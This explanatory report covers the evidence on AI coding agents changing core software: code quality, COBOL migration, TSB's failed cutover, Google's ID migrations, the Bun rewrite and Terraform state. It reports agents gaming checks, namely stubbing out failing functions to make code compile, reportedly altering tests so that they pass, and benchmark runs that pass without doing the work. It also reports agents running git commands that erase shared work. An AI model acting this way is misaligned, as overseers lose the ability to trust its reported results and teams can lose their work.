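File size may account for the whole effect. The typical unhealthy file had 2,146 lines and the typical healthy one 128, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the link between CodeHealth and cost was no longer distinguishable from zero. They argue that size is part of the problem, because badly designed code tends to end up in long files and splitting it up removes many code smells. But a long table of data would cost just as much to read without being badly designed. Size is less likely to explain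 the broken edits in the refactoring experiment, where every program had 60 to 120 lines.

The study did not check whether the comments were correct or the fixes worked, so it provides no evidence about m, the chance that checks miss a fault, which matters more for safety than the resources a review takes. More worryingly, Wirdemann and colleagues (2026), cited by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, found that tests written by language models tend to be less effective on code with lower CodeHealth. If that holds for business software, agents would be least effective at writing missing tests for the systems that most need them.

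### Whether agents clean up the mess

If messy code makes agents less reliable, a company could have agents clean it first. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents restructure code in practice, and identified 51,412 refactorings in 14,998 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made to open-source Java projects. In 26.1% of the commits, the agent stated that it was restructuring the code. The most common operation in those commits was renaming a variable, which made up 7.6% of refactorings, compared with 3.3% in an earlier study of human programmers.

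The median change in the number of code smells was zero. When agents moved part of a class (a unit of Java code) into a new one, the original typically shrank by dozens of lines, but such edits were uncommon, and the code they removed went into another file. Project maintainers merged 86.9% of the pull requests, but Horikawa and colleagues did not test whether the code still behaved as before. Nearly nine-tenths of the commits came from OpenAI's Codex, so other agents may edit code differently.

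More than a third of the refactorings were in commits whose messages did not mention refactoring. Someone reviewing a bug fix may therefore also have to check unannounced restructuring. Horikawa and colleagues recommend telling agents to put clean-up work in separate commits, which would also let a team undo the clean-up without losing the fix.

### Should code quality decide where agents work?

On this evidence, code quality deserves some weight, but less than tests. Qwen failed about 1.4 times as often on unhealthy programs as on healthy ones. In the invented figures for the invoice script and the payments service, good checks reduced m from 0.8 to 0.05, a factor of 16. With those values of m, Qwen would release a fault in about 1.4% of its edits to messy code with good checks, compared with about 15% of its edits to clean code with poor checks.

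The refactoring experiment can't show this directly, because every program came with tests. The researchers could count the broken edits only because the tests caught them. In an office script with no tests, the same edits would go straight into use. Messy code often lacks tests, since tangled code is hard to test. A low score is therefore a good reason to find out what tests exist before an agent starts. If there are none, the team has to write them first, as companies replacing old COBOL programs have found.

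Stronger models seem to narrow the gap, at least in absolute terms. It was 9 to 15 percentage points for the five small models and under 3 for Sonnet 4.5, and Trivedi and Schmitt found no meaningful gap with Sonnet 4.6. But both Sonnet models come from one company, and none of these experiments tested flagship models such as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Teams may also use better models to attempt bolder changes, and Sonnet 4.5 broke three times as many programs on its own as inside the more cautious Claude Code.

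The choice of model or agent affected how often programs broke much more than the state of the code did. Granite broke more than half of the healthy programs, while Claude Code broke about 5% of the unhealthy ones. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of merged code from five agents, found that agents differed more from one another than from human programmers on several measures of quality and maintenance. A rule that let every agent change clean code and none change messy code would therefore allow Granite to work on programs it usually breaks and bar Claude Code from programs it rarely breaks.

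## Replacing COBOL on mainframes

COBOL is a programming language from 1959 that banks, insurers and governments still use for some of their most important software. Much of it runs on mainframes, large computers built to process huge numbers of transactions. *IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) cites a 2017 Reuters estimate that $3 trillion of commerce passes through COBOL systems every day. A fault in one of these systems can affect millions of people, and most of the programmers who could have predicted such a fault have retired.

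The same systems are very reliable in daily use. A program that has calculated interest every night for thirty years has processed most of the kinds of input it will ever receive, and its operators have fixed or learned to work around the faults those inputs exposed. But this record applies only to the current version of the program, so it doesn't show that an edited version will be reliable.

COBOL programs are risky to edit for several reasons. Over the decades, programmers added conditions to handle events such as a court ruling or a discontinued product, often without writing down why. Programs also share files in which the position of each character determines its meaning, so if one program widens the customer number by a digit, the others will misread the columns after it. At night, dozens of jobs run in a fixed order, each working on the previous job's output, and they have to finish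 before the branches open. COBOL's rules about decimal places in arithmetic also differ from what most programmers now expect.

### Reading the old system

An agent usually begins a replacement by reading the source code and job schedules and listing which programs call one another, which files each one uses and in what order the overnight jobs run. It then writes out the business rules in plain language, for instance that accounts opened before 1987 pay no closing fee, and notes which lines of code implement each rule. Someone who knows the business can then confirm or correct the rules.

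An agent needs only a copy of the code to read and document a system, so it cannot damage the live one. A mistake in its notes does no harm until somebody acts on it, which gives people time to find it. An organisation can therefore let agents document a system that it would not let them change, and the documentation is useful even if the replacement never happens.

Companies that sell modernization tools mostly agree that AI has made reading old code cheaper. Anthropic's *COBOL modernization with AI* (2026), published in February to promote Claude Code, argues that modernization stalled because understanding old code cost more than rewriting it. It claims that Claude Code can automate much of the analysis, so that teams can modernize in "quarters instead of years". The article recommends moving one component at a time and leaves the customer's engineers to decide what to prioritize and whether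 the tests are sufficient. It names no customers and gives no error rates.

The sellers disagree about how much work remains after the code has been read. IBM, which makes mainframes, replied the same day through its software chief, Thomas (2026), who objected in *Lost in Translation* that translating code and modernizing a platform are different things. Mechanical Orchard's *AI improves the economics of modernization; it doesn’t change the risk* objects more specifically that much of a mainframe system's behaviour comes from outside the COBOL: from the timing of batch jobs, agreements with other systems about data, and products such as CICS, which manages transactions on IBM mainframes. Two banks can run nearly identical programs that behave differently because each bank has spent decades adapting what surrounds them. A correct translation of the code would therefore not guarantee the same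 behaviour.

Mechanical Orchard has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells a service that records a system's behaviour in production and checks new code against it. The objection is still a good one, and Google Cloud, a competitor that sells a translation product, accepts most of it. Writing for Google Cloud, Yahalom (2026) says in *Real-world mainframe modernization with AI* that a single transaction can span millions of lines of code and that the data formats have to change along with the programs.

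An academic experiment also found that agents were better at reading code than at rewriting it. In *AgentModernize*, Ahmed and Galib (2026) had agents extract a program's rules into a form that people could inspect before any agent wrote new code. The agents found 92.3% of the rules on a reference list, and 90.2% of the rules they extracted were correct. Ahmed and Galib concluded that generating the new code was the bottleneck. Letting the agents revise their code after feedback improved it in some test scenarios and made it worse in others.

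Even so, at that rate an agent would miss about 77 rules in a system with 1,000. A second agent reading the same code might find some of them. Checking what the system does is more dependable, because a missing rule will produce a wrong output in any test that depends on it.

### Building tests from production records

To write characterization tests for a mainframe program, a team can save everything the program read and wrote during one night's run, including interest rates and other reference tables. The new program must run with the same tables and the same date, or its results will differ for reasons unrelated to the code. The team also has to disguise customers' personal details without changing anything the calculation uses.

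A collection of such tests that both systems must pass is called a conformance suite. The team should run it on the old system first, since a test that the old system fails probably depends on something the team forgot to save. According to an account on the website Infrastructure as Code, participants from several COBOL projects at a retreat run by the consultancy Thoughtworks said they had built such a suite before translating anything. When the tests disagreed with the written specification, the teams trusted the tests, because the specification contained only what somebody had remembered to write down. The suite also kept agents rewriting different parts in parallel from producing incompatible designs.

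Some rewrites, such as that of the JavaScript runtime Bun, began with a strong test suite. A mainframe team usually has to build one, which can take more effort than translating the COBOL.

A test suite that compares only outputs can also give a false pass. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), which asks agents to move whole codebases to a different set of technologies, has a category for runs that pass every fixed check although the agent never migrated the code. A COBOL replacement could fail the same way if the new program called the old one and returned its answer. Running the tests on a machine without the old program would expose this.

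### One cent of interest

Suppose that a bank's overnight job calculates one day's interest on each savings account:

```cobol
01 BALANCE       PIC 9(7)V99.
01 ANNUAL-RATE   PIC V9(4).
01 INTEREST      PIC 9(5)V99.

COMPUTE INTEREST = BALANCE * ANNUAL-RATE / 365
```

The code after PIC sets the size of each field. INTEREST has room for five digits before the decimal point and two after it. If a result has more decimal places than the field can hold, COBOL cuts off the extra digits, unless the programmer has added the word ROUNDED. An agent translating this into Python might write:

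```python
interest = (balance * annual_rate / 365).quantize(
    Decimal("0.01"), rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP)
```

This version rounds to the nearest cent. At an annual rate of 5%, the two programs give these results:

| Balance | Exact interest | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,300 | $1.0000 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $2,500 | $0.3425 | $0.34 | $0.34 |
| $1,000 | $0.1370 | $0.13 | $0.14 |
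| $10,000 | $1.3699 | $1.36 | $1.37 |

A tester who tried only the first two balances would conclude that the translation was correct. But the two programs would give different results for about half of real accounts. A bank with 2 million accounts would pay out about $10,000 a night more than before, or $3.65 million a year. The overnight run could also stop. If another old program calculates the bank's total interest from the same balances and still cuts off the digits, the two totals will no longer match, and a job that compares them may halt the run.

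Replacing ROUND_HALF_UP with ROUND_DOWN fixes the fault. The tests cannot show whether the bank should round in the customer's favour. If the bank prefers rounding, it should make that change after the migration, so that until then any difference between the two systems indicates a fault.

Fields used partway through a calculation also affect the result. If the old program stores the daily rate with six decimal places, 5% divided by 365 becomes 0.000136, and a balance of $100,000 earns $13.60 a day instead of $13.69. An agent that removes this field because it looks unnecessary will change what the customer earns.

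Blain's own tool made this kind of mistake. It translates COBOL into Python by fixed rules, without a language model, and then uses a theorem prover to look for any input on which the two versions would differ. If it finds none, it reports that they are equivalent. In August 2026 Blain took 49 programs by other authors that had passed this check and ran them on a real COBOL implementation. In 24 of them, the translation got at least one value wrong, mainly because the prover treated numbers as having unlimited decimal places and did not account for COBOL cutting off digits. The result is more credible because it reflects badly on a tool that Blain's company makes, but Blain has not repeated the comparison since changing the software.

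Proof is still a long way from replacing tests. In two public collections of sample business applications, Blain's tool could fully model only one of 712 paragraphs, the named blocks of code in a COBOL program. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) points out that no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent, and that expert review is too slow for large systems.

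### How well agents translate COBOL

Most of the independent evidence comes from short programs. In *COBOL-Coder* (Dau, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a model trained specifically on COBOL correctly translated up to 84% of a set of small exercises into Java at the first attempt. *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, translating 319 COBOL programs with a median length of 32 lines into C and running each translation on about 500 inputs. Unaided models gave the right output for 29 to 39% of the inputs. With the paper's method, which feeds failed tests back to the model for repair, the best model reached 72%, but no translation was right on all of its inputs.

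Those models were small and are now old, and many of the inputs contained stray characters that a bank's other systems would normally filter out. A current model would very probably score higher. But a translation that fails on only a few inputs is the most dangerous kind for a bank, because it will pass a casual test.

Entin and colleagues also describe an alternative, GnuCOBOL, a free compiler that turns COBOL into C by fixed rules. It passes 9,700 of the 9,748 tests in an official suite for the language, but it turned one simple program into 283 lines of C, where a person would write about 20. A company that relies only on fixed rules may therefore keep its system's behaviour but end up with code that is harder to maintain than the COBOL. A language model produces code that people can read, but the company then has to check whether it works.

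Checking whether a migrated system still behaves like the original now takes more effort than migrating it. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code migrated 12 features of a company's Visual Basic 6 system in 59 minutes for about $50. It reproduced 70% of the original behaviour, but one feature whose rules were spread over several files kept only half of its functions. Two people then had to judge whether each of 160 business rules had survived. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) tested older models on 21 modernization tasks in other languages. At least 95% of the results compiled, but the best agent passed 48.2% of the tests.

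*Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system American Express has tried, in which a fixed set of rules translates COBOL into Java and an agent helps test the result. Ordinary software first generates inputs that send the COBOL program down as many different paths as possible. When it can find no new paths, the agent proposes a change that makes a new path reachable, and the system makes the same change to both programs. The system keeps the change only if it reaches new code and the two programs still agree, which means they execute the same blocks of code, make the same requests to outside systems in the same order, and finish with the same values. If they disagree, the agent can propose a repair to the translation rules.

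On a 4,114-line program resembling one in production, the tests reached 91.9% of the branches, the alternative routes a program can take at each decision. After the agent fixed the differences that earlier tests exposed, the Java matched the COBOL in all 166 tests. Using an agent here is sensible because a bad suggestion fails an automated comparison before it can affect anyone. But the test inputs were artificial, and substitutes stood in for the mainframe's databases and message queues, so the results cannot show how the Java would behave in the bank's real environment. According to the paper, the comparison also does not check for differences in floating-point rounding, preserves the old program's bugs, and is not enough by itself to approve a migration.

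No benchmark yet covers the most important systems. Companies rarely publish their production COBOL, and *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) argues that researchers therefore cannot establish when to trust AI methods for it. The paper uses agents to degrade clean COBOL so that it resembles decades-old code. Until there is better evidence, a bank has to rely on tests of its own system.

### What a clean parallel run proves

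In the parallel run, the bank sends every live transaction to both systems, but only the old one may answer customers. The bank has to block the new system from sending payments or letters, or customers would get duplicates. Google sells a product for this called Dual Run, which, according to Yahalom, compares the messages and data changes each system produces.

Some differences are harmless, such as the time each system finished, and the team has to set the comparison to ignore them. But a team can easily ignore too much. If it allowed differences of up to one cent to reduce the number of alerts, it would miss the interest fault in every affected account.

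Suppose that the run ends with no mismatches. If each transaction independently has a chance p of a mismatch, the chance that n transactions all match is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

One million transactions without an error therefore put the upper bound on the error rate at about 3 per million. A bank that processes 20 million transactions a day could still have about 60 errors every day, though the true number may well be zero.

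Three full days at this bank would provide 60 million transactions and bring the bound down to one error a day. But the calculation assumes the transactions are independent and representative of everything the system will have to handle. Three days in the middle of a month don't include month-end, when the bank charges fees, produces statements and runs programs that do nothing for the rest of the month, and a million correct card payments are no evidence that those programs work.

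Running both systems for a year would cover 12 month-ends. If none of the 12 had a fault, the same calculation, with each month-end as a single trial, would give an upper bound of 22% on the chance of a fault at the next one. The year would include only one year-end and possibly no leap day.

A sample can miss rare cases on ordinary days too. If one transaction in 5 million takes an unusual path, this bank processes four of them a day, but a sample of one million has an 82% chance of containing none. Blain gives the example of a tax program whose translation uses "less than" where the COBOL has "less than or equal to". The two versions agree on almost every income, but at exactly $191,950 the translation charges $15,356 too much.

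A team can test some rare cases deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. It can replay stored records from past month-ends and year-ends, and set the test system's clock to 29 February. It can also test values just below, at and just above every limit in the code. Agents are well suited to writing such tests, because a test with a poorly chosen input wastes little more than computing time. The team still needs people who remember what the bank does only once a year.

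### Cutover and TSB

After the parallel run, the bank has to switch customers to the new system. It can do this gradually, as in a canary release, starting with its own employees' accounts or one small product. This is harder than a gradual website release because each account's data has to move with it. While both systems are in use, the bank has to track which one holds the authoritative record for each account and copy every change to the other.

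If the new system copies its changes to the old one, the bank can return an account to the old system without losing the transactions made since it moved. This stops working once the new system stores something the old one has no field for, such as a new type of account. The bank should delay such features until it no longer needs the old system, and practise returning a group of accounts before it moves most of its customers. Once it has given up the option of returning accounts, it should remove the old code, since unused code can start running again, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital.

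TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, did most of its move to a new platform at once in April 2018, before AI coding agents existed. It left a system it rented from its former parent, Lloyds Banking Group, for a new version of the one used by its Spanish owner, Sabadell. Because TSB changed platforms rather than translating its old code, the case is evidence only about testing and cutover. In its *Final Notice* (2022), the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's bank regulators, fined TSB £18.9 million and described a "predominantly single migration event" after which a return to the old system would be largely impossible.

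The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking then broke down, all 550 branches had problems, and some of the trouble lasted for months. The BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* states that up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online.

The new platform ran in two data centres that were supposed to share the work, so that one could take over if the other failed. TSB had planned to test them together at full load. In the weeks before the move, it accepted a proposal from its supplier, an IT company within the Sabadell group, to test only one. The staff who agreed to this saw it as a technical matter, so they didn't document the decision or refer it to more senior staff. After the move, errors in how the two centres were configured to work together caused customers' online sessions to fail.

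The law firm Slaughter and May found similar problems in an independent review that TSB (2019) published. Tech Monitor quotes the firm's finding that the bank tested performance on equipment already serving customers, which limited what the testers could try. According to Computer Weekly, the firm also criticised the trials before the move for covering too little of the platform, and said that TSB's directors should have seen alternatives to moving everyone at once.

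The regulator attributes TSB's failures mainly to configuration, capacity and coding in the new platform, so a perfect translation would not have prevented them. A parallel run in one data centre could have produced a million matching transactions without revealing how the two centres behaved together. Agents make translation cheaper and faster, but the added speed might make things worse if managers shorten the testing to match. TSB set its original migration date, November 2017, before it knew how much work was involved, although its contract allowed it to stay on the Lloyds system until 2024.

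TSB had some warning before the main migration. It had already moved a few functions to the new platform in stages, and some of those moves led to outages and slow recoveries. The bank treated these as expected dips in service that would pass as the platform matured. Moving in stages protects customers only if a bad result at one stage can delay the next, but the regulator found that nobody had used the early failures to question whether the supplier was ready.

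## Google's code migrations and the Bun rewrite

Google and the developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, have both used AI to change software that many people rely on. Unlike most mainframe teams, they already had large test suites for their code. Google made similar small edits in thousands of places, while Bun's creator had agents rewrite the whole program in another language. The people who report these results also did the work, and they are employed by companies that sell AI models.

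### Making room for larger IDs

Google Ads identifies its users, merchants and campaigns by number. Programmers stored many of these IDs as 32-bit integers, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647, and as the business grew, Google expected to run out of numbers much sooner than planned. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa et al., 2025) explains that an ID past the limit could roll over to a negative number and cause an outage. Storing the IDs in 64 bits prevents this, but the code that handles them is in tens of thousands of places, and changing it all by hand would have taken an estimated several hundred engineer-years.

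If a programmer misses one of these places, the code may still compile and work for years. This invented line of Java copies an ID into a 32-bit variable:

```java
int copy = (int) customerId;
```

| customerId | copy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 2,147,483,648 | −2,147,483,648 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 1,410,065,408 |

A test that uses customer ID 5 passes whether or not anyone has fixed this line. With ID 10,000,000,000, the program silently uses 1,410,065,408 instead, which may be another customer's ID. Google therefore instructed its model to raise the IDs in the tests above ten billion while it changed the code. Without that change, even a very good test suite would have been a poor check on this migration. It also mattered that people read both the code and the tests, because the same model had edited both.

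Google developers once took about two years to migrate a single ID by searching for its name and editing the code by hand. The search returned unrelated IDs with similar names and missed lines that needed changing but did not contain the name. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that replaced this method. Every night, the system starts from an ID's definition and uses an index of Google's code to find the code that uses the ID, then the code that uses that code, up to five steps away. Fixed rules discard many irrelevant matches, and developers examine any matches the rules cannot classify.

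A version of Google's Gemini model, trained further on the company's own code, then receives each file with the suspect lines marked and a short instruction in English. It makes three attempts. The system rejects an attempt if:

- it changes only the spacing,
- the file no longer parses,
- the model itself, shown both versions, judges the change unnecessary,
- the code does not compile, or
- a regression test fails.

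Developers edit the remaining files by hand. Engineers had fixed the order of these steps, so the model wrote edits but did not choose what to do next, which means it was not quite an agent. Nikolov and colleagues found that letting a model plan the work was often unnecessary and added complexity.

A developer reads each change, corrects it and sends it to the team that owns the code. Over twelve months, three developers migrated 39 IDs this way, sending 595 changes to 306 reviewers in 149 teams. For the two IDs that required the most editing, Google also released the changes slowly and watched for harm, without help from the automated system.

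| Who wrote the change | Share of the 595 changes |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 36% |
| The model, with corrections by a developer | 38% |
| A developer alone | 26% |

The model made 69% of the edits, measured in characters. Nikolov and colleagues attributed 80% of Google Ads changes to the model in their own count, but they add that a person had to undo some of what it wrote in most cases.

The developers estimated that the system halved the time a migration took. Nobody timed the work or ran a controlled comparison, and the developers had helped shape the tool. The share of time saved was smaller than the share of code the model wrote, probably because people still have to review and release the code. In another Google migration, which updated 5,359 old test files in three months, about 87% of the AI-generated code was committed unchanged. The team limited how many changes it produced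 each week to avoid overwhelming the reviewers.

### Google's later migrations

Google's move to servers with Arm processors depended much less on AI. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 38,156 commits from the effort to make x86 software also run on Arm. Automation that followed fixed rules produced 84% of them. Most were tiny edits to configuration files.

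Once a program's tests pass, a monitoring system runs it on a few Arm machines and compares its errors and crashes with those of the x86 copies. If the Arm version does worse, the system takes the program off Arm, reports a bug to the program's owners and tries again 30 days later. In one group of these migrations, Google rolled back 1.8% of applications in early testing and less than 0.8% in the final phase. Since the changes had already been through Google's tests, these rates give a rough idea of how often a strong test suite misses a problem that appears in production.

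Google also built an agent to repair programs that failed to build or pass their tests on Arm. It solved 30% of 245 problems taken from past commits. Christopher and colleagues warn that some of its fixes could be wrong in ways the tests did not catch.

Google has since reported larger gains in less detail. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (2026) describes agents that move machine-learning models from one programming framework to another in "a fraction of the time" people would need. According to *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), Google had language models judge the complex cases using checklists, which is a weaker test than running both versions on the same inputs. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, claimed in April 2026 that one complex migration had gone six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. Semafor's *Google CEO says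 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) described such claims as nearly impossible to check.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Many developers run their applications on Bun, and its command-line program gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it to run Claude Code. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a programming language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer. Bun suffered from memory leaks, in which a program never releases memory it has finished with, and from crashes caused by using memory after releasing it. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many attempts to use memory that has already been released.

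*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents using an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code in 11 days. Sumner first spent about three hours with the model writing a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Agents then worked out how long the program needed each piece of memory, and he tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

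He ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 agents at a time. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the code change but not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They caught, for example, code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice. Since all the agents ran on Claude, they could still have missed the same errors.

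At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, but none of it worked yet. After they untangled dependencies between parts of the program, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the agents.

Several things went wrong during the rewrite. Within two minutes of starting on the full set of files, agents sharing a copy of the code were running git commands that could hide or erase one another's unfinished work, so Sumner prohibited those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced the functions that had errors with empty ones. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. Some of Bun's tests use up a machine's network connections or write gigabytes to disk, so he used the operating system to limit what each of their processes could consume. The machine still ran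 out of disk space and crashed several times. These accidents did little harm because the agents were working on copies of the code, and no customer was using the result.

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and check the program's behaviour from outside, so the same suite could test both the Zig and the Rust versions. On Linux the suite has 60,624 tests, which make 1.39 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the rewrite on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that none were being skipped.

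He estimates that the same job would have taken three engineers a year. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, points out that many open-source maintainers could not afford this, and that the figure does not seem to include the cost of the servers that ran the tests.

### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, faults that the rewrite had introduced, and said the team had fixed all of them. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. This pair of lines is a simplified version of one of his examples:

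```text
Zig:   assert(addFile(page) == expected);
Rust:  debug_assert!(add_file(page) == expected);
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. Zig always adds the file, but Rust adds it only in debug builds, which developers use for testing. Rust removes the whole line from the release builds that users get, so some web pages stopped updating properly during development, although the debug build worked.

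Another regression appeared only in large projects. An agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048, which lowered the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. Bun's 1.39 million checks cover what its developers thought to test, not a sample of how people use it, so passing them all is weak evidence that Bun will work on a project with 300,000 files.

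Tests can also miss memory leaks. The last Zig version of Bun passed its tests even though it leaked about 3 MB each time a program used it to bundle a certain 60-file project. After 2,000 of these builds it was using 6,745 MB, compared with 609 MB for the Rust version once the team had improved its leak detection. A faithful translation could have kept this leak and still passed. Speed also has to be measured separately, and the Rust version was 2 to 5% faster in the team's benchmarks.

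The team ran 11 rounds of AI-assisted security review after the merge. It also began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, feeding them huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests. The compiler's protection is incomplete because about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer has to guarantee some of what the compiler normally checks.

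Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported in May that critics had found tests altered so that the Rust version would pass, and that users were reporting faults the Zig version did not have. Sumner's claim that nobody skipped or deleted a test could be true even if tests were altered. Some alterations may have been legitimate. One test expected Bun to give up on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and it failed because of an improvement: the Rust version used less memory and read the file successfully. Somebody has to read every altered test to tell changes like this from ones that hide a fault. A team planning a similar rewrite could avoid this dispute by giving agents read-only access to the tests and having a person approve each exception.

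### From merge to release

Sumner merged the rewrite in May but was not yet confident enough to release it. Volunteers could install a preview, and Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June. Willison (2026) supports the claim that Claude Code had switched, as he found the version number 1.4.0 inside his own copy when the newest public release of Bun was still 1.3.14. Sumner writes that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Anthropic could thus try the new version on its own product first, though Claude Code's users had not necessarily chosen to test a preview of Bun.

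The stable release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a developer who builds on Bun, lists the release dates that Sumner announced and missed, beginning with 7 July. The release also included many new features, which may have caused part of the delay. The 11-day figure for the rewrite does not include the months of testing and repair that followed.

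The release announcement *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) says that the new version fixes more than 2,900 issues and passes 97% of the tests for several parts of Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. The Node.js tests are useful evidence because they come from another project. Sumner counted 19 regressions six weeks before this release, so the count excludes any that users of the stable version found later.

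### Many small edits or one large change

Google's migrations were easier to control because the company could divide them. Each of the 595 changes went to people who knew that part of the code, and a team could reject or reverse one without stopping the others. A fault that the tests missed would often affect only one team's software. But the model might make the same mistake in hundreds of places, which is one reason to release such edits slowly.

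The Bun rewrite added just over a million lines in a single change. At an assumed, generous rate of 500 lines an hour, one person would need about a working year to read it. Sumner read much of the code alongside the original, but he mainly checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences and following the guide. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. This approach is sensible at that scale, but it makes the tests far more important than when a person has read every line.

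Sumner rejected a gradual rewrite because it would have needed temporary code to connect the finished and unfinished parts. Google used such code when it replaced an old Java library for handling dates and times. It inserted conversion functions wherever migrated code connected to old code, so it could migrate the parts whose reviewers were available and leave the rest. Team leads estimated that AI cut the time needed to migrate small groups of files by 89%, but large groups remained difficult.

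Rollback also differs between the two. A user who has trouble with the new Bun can reinstall the last Zig version, but Google can reverse an ID migration only until it issues an ID above 2,147,483,647, which the old code cannot store.

### Who can maintain the result

At Google, the teams that owned the code before a migration still own it afterwards. They have seen the edits, and a 64-bit ID is no harder to understand than a 32-bit one. But Nikolov and colleagues write that any long-term effect on code quality "remains to be seen".

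Sumner says Bun's Rust code follows the Zig code closely, so anyone who understood the old version will understand the new one. This is a good reason to translate first and redesign later. But the similarity helps the existing team more than newcomers, and it will fade as agents restructure the code into more typical Rust. A faithful translation also preserves old design problems. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) says Bun's code quality had worried the Zig team for years, though he is not a neutral judge because he created Zig and Bun was one of its best-known users.

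The larger question is whether people can keep up with what agents have added since. Lockwood counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's automated account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day. Piirainen reports that in one month the account made 15,800 commits and Sumner 790, and quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". No small team can carefully read 500 commits a day, although unmerged pull requests do no harm and Sumner says that people review the ones that come from fuzzing. Google, by contrast, held back its model so that reviewers could keep up.

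A team in this position may also come to depend on a particular model. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely mentions a period when US export controls had made Fable unavailable. If a serious fault had appeared then, Bun's developers would have had to fix it with another model or by hand, in code that few people had read in full.

### What other organizations would need

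These cases are good evidence that AI can change core software, provided the software has strong tests and a careful release process. Google keeps nearly all its code in one repository, indexes every reference, runs tests on each change, and has tools that split a large edit among the code's owners. Few organizations have all of this, and even Google has accidents, such as its cloud outage of June 2025. Ziftci and colleagues think other companies could adapt their workflow, but acknowledge that results from Google's environment may not carry over.

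The Bun rewrite needed less infrastructure than Google's migrations, but it had an unusually large test suite that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, a leader who had written the first version himself, early access to a powerful model, and an owner with a popular product to try the result on. Money is probably the most temporary obstacle for other companies, since the price of a given level of AI capability tends to fall. They would find it harder to make up for a lack of tests or of someone who knows what correct behaviour looks like.

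Bun was also easier to replace than many core systems because it had no user accounts or payment records to move. Successful migrations are more likely to become public than failed ones, since a company that abandons an AI rewrite has little reason to write about it.

Smaller organizations can still use some of these methods without Google's tools. A team can write tests that check a program from outside, so the tests stay valid if the program is rewritten in another language. It can try an agent on three files before giving it a thousand, and limit the number of changes to what its reviewers can read.

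## Agents' changes to infrastructure configuration

The effect of a change to infrastructure as code depends on the text of the pull request that a team reviews and also on the infrastructure tool's record of what it has already built. If that record is wrong, a routine command can delete a live system.

### How Terraform decides what to change

This shortened entry in a Terraform configuration file asks for a database:

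```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "courses" {
  instance_class    = "db.t3.medium"
  allocated_storage = 100
}
```

Terraform also keeps a state file, which links each name in the configuration to one real resource in the company's cloud account. Here it would link the name "courses" to one database at AWS.

The command `terraform plan` retrieves the current settings of every resource in the state file from the cloud provider and compares them with the configuration. It then lists what Terraform would create, change or delete, without making the changes. `terraform apply` makes them. It normally shows the plan first and waits for someone to type "yes", but an auto-approve option skips this confirmation. `terraform destroy` deletes every resource listed in the state file.

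The same live database of 100 GB can lead to very different plans:

| Configuration | State file | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| "courses", 100 GB | Lists the database as "courses" | No change |
| "courses", 200 GB | Lists the database as "courses" | Enlarge the database |
| "courses", 100 GB | Empty | Create a second database |
| No database | Lists the database as "courses" | Delete the database |
| "students", 100 GB | Lists the database as "courses" | Delete the database and create an empty one |

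If the state file is empty, Terraform plans a second database because it does not search the account for resources missing from its state. In the last row, an engineer has only renamed a resource in the configuration. Terraform treats this as removing one resource and adding another, unless the engineer also adds an instruction that the resource has moved. A reviewer who saw only the edited line could easily mistake the change for harmless tidying.

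### The DataTalks.Club deletion

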